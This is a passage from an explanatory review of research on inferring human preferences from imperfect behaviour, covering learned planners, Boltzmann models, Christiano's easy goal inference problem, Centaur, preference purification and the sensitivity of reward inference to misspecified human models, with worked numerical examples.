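Shah and colleagues turned these operations into two algorithms. The known-rewards algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 policies whose rewards the observer knows, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The near-optimal algorithm gets no true rewards. It first simulates 7,000 policies of an optimal agent in random mazes and trains the planner to copy them. It then uses the planner to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 policies of the real subject, and trains the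 planner and rewards jointly on those policies. The algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to set the starting point for this joint training, just as the donut example started from w = 1.

### What the 2019 experiment found

The subjects were simulated agents that moved through random mazes on a 14 × 14 grid with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and they sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. The six types were an optimal agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident agent that underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident agent that overestimated it. Each type had one version without noise and one with Boltzmann noise.

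Shah and colleagues scored each algorithm by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For the baselines, they trained the same network to copy an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, without adapting it to the subject. In a further comparison, they replaced the network with an exact planner, a smoothed version of value iteration with no parameters to learn. The table averages their results over the six subjects of each kind.

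| How the observer gets the planner | Six subjects without noise | Six subjects with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, not learned | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

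Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because it didn't require knowing in advance whether the subject was noisy. For the six subjects without noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimality, even though five of those subjects had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased agent often reaches the best square eventually, and an observer who knows the best square can collect nearly all the reward by going there and staying. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive ones, the known-rewards algorithm recovered 98.5% of the reward, compared with 77.3% for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise.

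Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from using a network as the planner was much larger than the benefit of learning. For the optimal subject without noise, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners 87 to 89%. The exact planner also did better for every biased subject without noise, although its model of each was slightly wrong. Their conclusion doesn't extend to the noisy subjects, for whom the exact planner recovered less than half of the reward on average, probably because its fixed settings didn't allow for so much noise. An exact planner that also fitted the noise level might have done well on both groups, but Shah and colleagues didn't report one.

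The experiment also measured how often each method predicted the subject's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal subject without noise, the results were:

| Method | Reward recovered | Actions predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

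Joint training without the optimal starting point was the best predictor for all twelve subjects, but it never recovered more than 2.6% of the reward, while the worst predictor recovered nearly all of it. Many squares have several equally good moves, which limits the accuracy any method can reach and may partly explain the exact planner's low score. An engineer who chose between these methods by testing their predictions would still have picked joint training without the optimal starting point, even though its inferred rewards were useless.

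### Better planners since 2019

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did. Their network planned for only ten rounds, partly because backpropagation through many rounds takes a lot of computation. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoided backpropagating through the rounds. Once the values have settled, another round leaves them unchanged, and the program can calculate the effect of a reward from that condition alone. For example, if a single square has v = r + 0.5 × v, the effect of r on v must satisfy effect = 1 + 0.5 × effect, so it is 2. Working back through the rounds would give 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2 slowly. The computation needed for the backward calculation therefore no longer grows with the length of the plan.

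Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, extended the networks to mazes of 100 × 100 squares, which can take thousands of planning steps to solve. Both papers measured how well the networks plan, and their results are good reason to think that the gap between a network and an exact planner would now be smaller. However, an observer can't determine from better planning which of two reversed explanations is correct.

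In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) start with a network that already drives well in a simulator, so they don't need to train a planner for each person. They imitate an inattentive driver by hiding some of the other vehicles from the network. In their model, a driver chooses which objects to notice by weighing the benefit of noticing each one against the effort, with a personal bias towards certain kinds of objects. They infer a driver's biases by searching for those that make the driver's path most probable. They simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, and 12 minutes of driving per driver were enough to recover three such biases reliably.

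They also tried standard IRL on a simulated driver on a small grid who tended to overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, as well as noise and discounting. The closest fit was still noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal, because no such bonus reproduces the behaviour of someone who doesn't see the ice. But their own method assumes that the observer knows the rewards and the possible kinds of bias. They leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

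### Learning the reward without a planner

The largest improvement on Shah and colleagues' test came from dropping the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of policies and known rewards to map behaviour directly to reward. The network came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of subject and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm for each. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it does better because it doesn't have to approximate the subject's planning and then work backwards through the approximation.

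The method can even learn that behaviour is aimed at the wrong place. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of the place it was meant to reach. A robot trained on the inferred reward still covered 93% of the distance to the real goal, compared with 96% for one trained on the true reward. In another test, the arm only gestured towards the place where an object was meant to go. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward, while methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

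These results depend on labelled examples. The robot experiments normally used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method's answer approaches the average true reward among cases with the same behaviour. Suppose that, among labelled people who take the donut 70% of the time, 95% prefer donuts by 0.85 and 5% prefer apples by 0.85. The method will infer a preference for donuts of about 0.76 for all of them. The behaviour is still ambiguous, and the method resolves the ambiguity using a prior over planners that comes from the labels.

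In a simulation, the researcher sets the rewards and so has perfect labels. For real people, researchers have to find tasks in which they already know what people want. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the labels from people's comparisons, occasional annotations or facial expressions, but these are all behaviour too, and interpreting them requires its own assumptions. The method also requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. A person's choices in a game with prize money may be poor evidence of why they scroll on their phone at night, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

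### The Boltzmann policy distribution

One compromise between a fixed planner and a fully learned one is to assume that people are roughly rational but allow their errors to be consistent. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) consider someone who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row when a shorter one was available. If the observer knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly, Boltzmann rationality predicts the short route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first, because it treats each choice as independent of past errors.

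Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(beta × J(π)),

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy π collects on average. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person keeps the policy they have. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

Suppose people take route A with a fixed daily probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the other, shorter route gives a reward that is higher by 1 each day. If J is the average reward per day and beta is 2, the observer initially assigns these three policies probabilities of 61%, 27% and 12%, and predicts route A with a probability of 31%. After four days of route A, the prediction rises to 83%. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, the prediction would stay at 12% throughout.

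Realistic tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the situation and a list of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list of numbers stands for one policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are successful and varied. This step requires only the task and its rewards, not human data.

The model was tested on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in all three kitchens. The new model adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes and did nearly as well as a model trained on many other people's games. The recorded players often repeated the same inefficient move when a situation came up again.

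Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the rewards were known, and left inferring them to future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward when it isn't. In the route example, an observer might start out thinking it equally likely that either route is better for the person by 1. After four days of route A, ordinary Boltzmann rationality gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the person prefers it. With the three possible policies, the odds are about 4 to 1, and they never exceed 5 to 1 however many days the person takes route A, because a habit would produce the same record. This suggests that an observer who allows for consistent errors can learn much less from repetition about what a person wants. The model still assumes that good policies are the most probable, and Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may work badly for people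 who are very far from optimal.

### Fitting wants and errors to language models

Researchers who study real people can't check inferred preferences against the true ones. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) came closer to such a check by assigning preferences to language models. They wrote instructions for 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment, and gave them to three models. The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they were given. In one game, players contribute to a common good; in another, they contribute to avert a possible loss; and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

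The model of preferences has four parameters. With own and partner standing for the players' total earnings in tokens, the utility of an outcome is

U = [m × ((1 − a) × own + a × partner) − q × |own − partner| + e × environment] / 10,

where m, the size of q, and e add up to one. The parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner, and a positive q represents a dislike of inequality. Five more parameters describe errors: how reliably the player picks better options, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only at the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. The researchers fitted all nine together by Bayes' rule, separately for each language model, persona and game.

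The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Abels and colleagues tested predictions by dividing the 500 scenarios of each game into four groups and predicting the choices in each group from a model fitted to the other three. The joint model predicted choices better than one that fixed the preferences at the instructed values and fitted only the errors, and the improvement was statistically significant on all six measures in every game. It also predicted them better than a model that fitted the preferences but assumed almost perfect planning.

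Abels and colleagues say that joint fitting doesn't establish a unique division between preferences and decision-making, and they don't claim that their joint model found the language models' true preferences, including where the models departed from their instructions. A small contribution, for example, may come from little concern for the partner, from looking only one round ahead, or from discounting later benefits. As in the donut example, the data also leave the scale of the preferences undetermined, so the researchers made the weights add up to one.

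The estimates for the persona that cares only about the environment show how errors could be mistaken for preferences. The persona's instructed environmental weight is 1, and the average estimates were 0.99 in the game about averting losses, 0.88 in the common-good game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The instruction may have had less influence in the shared-resource game, or the language models may have misjudged which choices would preserve the resource. None of the five error parameters describes such a misjudgement, so the fit would lower the environmental weight to account for it. The lower weight would improve predictions in new scenarios of the same game, because the same misjudgement would recur in them.

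Predicting behaviour in a different game is a harder test. In most comparisons, a joint model fitted in one game predicted the chosen action in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. This suggests that the fitted parameters capture a stable part of each language model's behaviour. But Abels and colleagues carried over both the preferences and the error parameters, so the result doesn't show that the joint model separated preferences from errors correctly.

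## The view that defining mistakes is the whole problem

Abels and colleagues could fit preferences and errors together and predict choices well without knowing whether they had separated the two correctly. In 2015 Christiano argued that separating them is the main difficulty in learning what people want, and that better prediction will not overcome it.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including sequences the person will never encounter. The observer only has to find some reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, because real observers face the same task with limited data and computing power. He considers it wide open, and thinks it would be hard to solve even if the person were making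 simple decisions in a toy world.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and prove that it fits any reward function. Christiano offers no theorem. His argument concerns the kind of progress that would help:

1. A machine that decides by predicting the person perfectly will do exactly what the person would have done.
2. To do better, it has to keep some of the person's behaviour and discard the rest.
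3. The model of the person's mistakes determines which part it discards.
4. Researchers usually choose the model that predicts best, but predictive accuracy can't identify the right model of mistakes, because good decisions and mistakes are both behaviour that the model has to predict.

The donut eater illustrates the last step. A common score for predictions is the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average, over all choices, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the person did. Lower is better, and assigning 50% to each of two options scores 0.69. If the person takes the donut 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores −0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.61, the best that any fixed forecast can do. An assistant that treats the apples as mistakes will always order donuts, and one that treats the donuts as mistakes will always order apples. As forecasts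 of the person, both policies have an infinite score, because each assigns zero probability to something the person does. But the models of the person behind the two assistants both predict a 70% chance of donuts, so they score 0.61.

A correct model of mistakes helps an observer with limited data in new situations, such as the unfamiliar café, but Christiano's table already contains the person's behaviour there. If the person chooses donuts 70% of the time in the canteen and 40% of the time in the café, the observer still has to decide which figure better reflects what the person wants. The person may choose fewer donuts in the café because they are free of a bad habit there, or because they are too self-conscious to order one.

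Christiano grants that observers can solve the problem for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, the task for which IRL improved Google Maps. He doubts that the same method could work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. One reason is that a driver's destination provides a standard for calling a turn wrong, while people who design a city disagree about what it is for.

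He also doubts that researchers can write a general model of mistakes by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by what a person wants. He expects a model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Evans and colleagues did recover Alice's preference for the café with an incomplete list of biases, but this worked because they had already classed her impatience as a bias.

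Christiano still calls preference inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because work on it can start with useful present-day systems. He wants researchers to concentrate on modelling mistakes and on finding policies better than those the systems learn from.

### Centaur and its successors

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and asked what else an observer would need. Prediction has since improved a great deal. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They gave Centaur the text of each session, including the instructions, but trained it only to predict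 the participants' responses.

The table gives negative log-likelihoods for people whose data was not used in training. Scores can't be compared across rows because the tasks have different numbers of possible responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
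| Familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It did better than those models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also imitates people specifically, since in a test with economic games it predicted human players' choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35%.

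Later work suggests that prediction in these experiments is approaching its limit. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. With suitable training settings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants, and they found that more participants of the same kind would add little. Larger models still did clearly better on unfamiliar experiments. When Oh and Gobet hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned. This counts against critics' suspicion that such models merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices.

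Centaur's training gave it no way to separate wants from mistakes. Some of the experiments have correct answers, such as the right category for a shape, but the experimenters supplied them. The training rewarded Centaur as much for predicting a person's wrong answer as for predicting a right one. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable but explain nothing about how people choose. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

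A readable model of the choices would not be enough either. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help develop a short formula for how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. The formula combines two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, and it fits the choices about as well as Centaur does. But it doesn't show whether someone who counts ratings is making a mistake or sensibly saving effort.

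Developers who train language models to give better answers already face the choice in Christiano's second step. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models before and after their developers had turned them into assistants, using a larger collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants. Models trained to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's behaviour slightly worse than the versions they started from. The researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human shortcuts and biases. Developers can use logic to define the correct answer to a logic puzzle, but they have no such standard for a choice between a donut and an apple.

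### The inner rational agent

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", propose a general standard of this kind. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. With this standard, an observer could correct for people's errors and recover their underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that consistent preferences are always there to recover.

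In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Even a model that predicted both values perfectly wouldn't settle this.

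Infante and colleagues test the general standard with an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. If his reasons favour the fruit, he will take it wherever it is on the counter. But even if he knows exactly how each option would affect his health and enjoyment, those facts may not settle how much health matters compared with enjoyment. In that case, he makes no reasoning error by following his inclination, which still depends on the display, so removing every error from Joe's thinking would not reveal a stable preference. If rationality required SuperReasoner to rank the two anyway, he could invent a ranking, but Joe would not already have had it.

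On this account, purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a consistent chooser inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has given a psychological explanation of how this agent reasons. The slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic reactions does not clearly fit the role. It probably evolved later, to support the automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

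Their criticism also applies to models that write biases into the planner. In one example they discuss, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which people misweigh probabilities and are especially averse to losses, then resets those parameters to their "unbiased" values and follows the corrected preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that someone who pays extra for certainty need not have a false belief about any probability, even if the model shows that they choose *as if* they had one. They accept the method if the doctor regards it as *regularisation*, a way to tidy inconsistent data so that a decision is possible, and doesn't claim to have found the patient's true preferences.

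The argument shows that people may lack stable wants, but not that they always do. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake, because everyone agrees that a lower price is better. As with Christiano's driver, the standard for judging the choice is clear beforehand.

Defenders dispute that purification needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). In *'On the Econ within'*, the critics Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. A structural account avoids the implausible psychology, but it doesn't settle the value of the mug, because a person is consistent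 whether they value it at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

### Preferences that people construct

Psychologists explain the two prices by saying that people often work out a preference when asked for it, and that the way they are asked affects the result. In an early example from the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people who chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the large one. Their 2006 collection on such findings is titled *The Construction of Preference*.

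*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work and proposes that people decide in three stages. They evaluate the options by separate standards, such as taste and health, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then act. The weighing depends on context, so a calorie count on the menu could change the donut eater's choice without changing how much they like donuts or care about health. Some comparisons may have no answer. The paper's example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A reward function can't represent two options as incomparable, because it gives each one a number and any two numbers can be compared.

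An observer could still learn the standards that go into such decisions, even if the final preferences vary. To identify errors, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort rationally, and giving more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. They hope this avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it favours explanations on which people are trying to act sensibly. This assumption is more informative than simplicity, and it helps to explain why a hurried person relies on habit. But the approach ties preferences to what people would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed, and SuperReasoner's choice of cake shows that more thought may not produce an answer.

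More broadly, they propose that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy a person's preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. They regard the comparisons that raters make in RLHF as judgements of whether an answer meets certain criteria, not as evidence of what the raters themselves want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that the training data record people's judgements at one moment, while the users and the world keep changing.

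With this target, a machine no longer needs a complete reward function for each person. A rule such as "order what the customer asks for" can settle many cases without a theory of the customer's mistakes. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful still requires inferring the other person's goals. An assistant that must choose a snack without instructions still needs to know whether choosing the donuts was a mistake.

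### Ranking options by choices alone

Economists have also tried to do without hidden preferences while still using people's choices as the guide. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser should ignore, such as which option is the default. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked.

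Suppose a person values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. They would take $10 over the mug whether or not they already own it, so $10 ranks above the mug. They would likewise take the mug over $2. But if offered $5, they keep the mug if they own it and take the money if they don't, so the two are unranked. The method gives clear advice only for amounts below $3.12 or above $7.12. It gives no ranking for the donut eater, who sometimes chooses each snack when the other is available.

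An incomplete ranking can still be useful. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. They also prove that no other ranking that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs of options. As the inconsistencies in a person's choices become smaller, the results approach those of ordinary economics.

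But a machine that follows this ranking can improve only on choices that someone has excluded as inadmissible, so the rule for excluding choices has the same function as Christiano's model of mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and don't realise that traffic is coming from the right. Few people would object to excluding that choice.

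Other conflicts involve no misunderstanding. Suppose someone can choose a four o'clock snack either that morning or at four, and always chooses as follows.

| Snacks available | Choice in the morning | Choice at four |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, apple | apple | donut |
| Donut, cracker | donut | donut |
| Apple, cracker | apple | apple |
| All three | apple | donut |

The ranking depends on which column counts:

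| Admissible choices | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Both columns | donut and apple both above cracker, but unranked against each other |
| Morning only | apple, then donut, then cracker |
| Four o'clock only | donut, then apple, then cracker |

One could argue for the morning choices because temptation is weaker at a distance, or for the four o'clock choices because people only fully appreciate a snack when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same conflict and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Letting the person decide which choice should count doesn't resolve it either, because they would have to decide before four o'clock, at a distance from the snack, as in the morning.

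Redescribing the options would remove the conflict, but the person's choices would then no longer show what an assistant should order. If "a donut chosen in the morning" and "a donut chosen at four" are different things, the person is consistent, but "a donut chosen by the assistant" is a third thing that the person has never chosen or rejected. To get any guidance, the observer has to decide which differences between situations don't matter.

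The decisions about which differences to ignore and which choices to exclude are both normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Bernheim and Rangel's method makes these assumptions explicit, whereas a model of biases can hide them. For example, an observer who explains the switch to donuts by hyperbolic discounting and then corrects for the discounting as a bias has already decided that the morning choice is the one that counts.

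## What a wrong model of the person costs

An observer who treats Alice as rational gets her preference backwards, while one who only misjudges how impatient she is still gets it right. So some errors in a policy model matter much more than others. Researchers who treat people as roughly rational expect small errors in the model to do little damage, while those who write biases into the model, or try to learn them, think that leaving out a systematic bias can ruin the inference. No model of a person will ever be exact, so both groups need to know how quickly the inferred preferences get worse as the model becomes less accurate.

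### Wrong models that predict well

According to Steinhardt and Evans, an observer can be wrong about what a person is able to do, what they know, and what they are planning. If the observer thinks a commuter could have taken a train that wasn't running, the commuter will seem to dislike trains. Mistakes can start even earlier, when software identifies actions in a video. Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the blow as an action already assumes that it is evidence of what the pilot wants.

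Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who believes that this person enjoys dull work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another observer understands the plan but wrongly expects two days off, and gets only 98 right. The first observer's model would score higher on predictive accuracy, but it would wrongly predict that the person carries on with the dull work even when a short cut to the goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans add that web services mostly record short snapshots of many people, or only the online part of a life. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam or the job that followed.

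### Biases as changes to one equation

To measure the damage, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many different biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + gamma × V(s′)].

Value iteration repeats this calculation in each round, where s′ is the next situation. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation.

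| Part | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | choose by the Boltzmann rule | random error |
| Probabilities P | exaggerate or flatten them, or tilt them towards good or bad outcomes | illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| Reward r | compress large amounts and weigh losses differently from gains | loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | put the peak in place of the total | caring only about the most intense moment |
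| Discounting | lower gamma, stop planning after h steps, or discount hyperbolically | short-sightedness |

The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 situations and 2 actions each. Three situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible sizes, which makes 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so no errors could come from a poor search.

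The score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores ln 64 = 4.16. One who becomes confident of a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of only 0.1% scores 6.91. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with beta = 10 sometimes scored worse than one who ignored the behaviour. Using the wrong model increased the loss far more than any difference between the biases did.

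In one of their examples, set on a small grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because they don't notice a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer assumes the person compared the two, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength got much better results than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low gamma and a limited number of planning steps, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This supports the argument that an imperfect list of biases is better than none, at least when the list includes something close to the person's real bias.

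### What a short-sighted driver reveals

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In their driving example, a simulated driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer knows everything except which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed.

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much speed matters to them, so the observer learns almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake the car in front if it matters enough.

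| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally likely values, guessing scores ln 4 = 1.386. The three-step result is close to ln 2 = 0.693, the score if two of the values led to overtaking and two to merging. The five-step result equals 0.75 × ln 3, the score if one value led to different behaviour from the other three. The short-sighted driver thus drives worse, but its preferences are easier to infer because different preferences lead to visibly different mistakes.

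In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion helped the observer at some strength, given enough data. Strong optimism helped most. But Chan and colleagues chose the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made the inference worse. The result is no evidence that real people's biases have the helpful strengths. The observer also has to know the bias to benefit, and the same swerve would mislead an observer who took the driver for a careful planner.

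### When small errors stay small

The Boltzmann model in these tests was often badly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study what happens when the model is only slightly wrong. They measure its error by the *KL divergence*, the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the model instead of the true probabilities. The donut eater with the habit chooses donuts 70% of the time, but the plain Boltzmann model with the true rewards predicts 40%, a divergence of 0.18.

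Their first theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as turning a dial. For any model of the person, any record of actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the observer's estimate of this person's rewards is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

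In an example adapted from Hong and colleagues, a person who likes a cold room sets a heater between 0 and 1. A quirk makes them a billion times more likely than they otherwise would be to stop within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never stop there, so a model that omits the quirk is nearly perfect. But an observer who uses that model and has seen only one setting, 0.9, will conclude that the person likes heat. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since the quirk has to be at exactly the setting the observer happened to see.

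Their second theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

Halving the divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the squared error. The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the behaviour best. It also assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the rewards, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, the second assumption means that if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more often.

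Many simulated biases seem to meet the second condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. The habitual donut eater doesn't meet it either. However little this person likes donuts, they still take one at least half the time, so the curve flattens out instead of continuing to bend. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee even for this simple bias.

The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

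2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |gamma₁ − gamma₂| / [(1 − gamma₁)(1 − gamma₂)],

where gamma₁ is the discount factor the observer assumes and gamma₂ is the person's own. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3. A model that gave all four actions equal probability could never have a divergence above ln 4 = 1.39.

Their experiments are more reassuring than these numbers. In simulated mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model. This is useful evidence, but the test had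 only one unknown number, and the researchers built a single imitation of all ten players. They also improved the model by moving it directly towards the players' real behaviour, which researchers can't do when they don't already know how people really behave.

### Which errors each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out for the three standard models when an observer with unlimited data can misdescribe a person and still draw the right conclusion. A weak criterion for success requires the inferred rewards to have the same best policies as the true ones. A strict criterion requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

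| The observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | a wrong positive beta |
| Reward plus entropy | a wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

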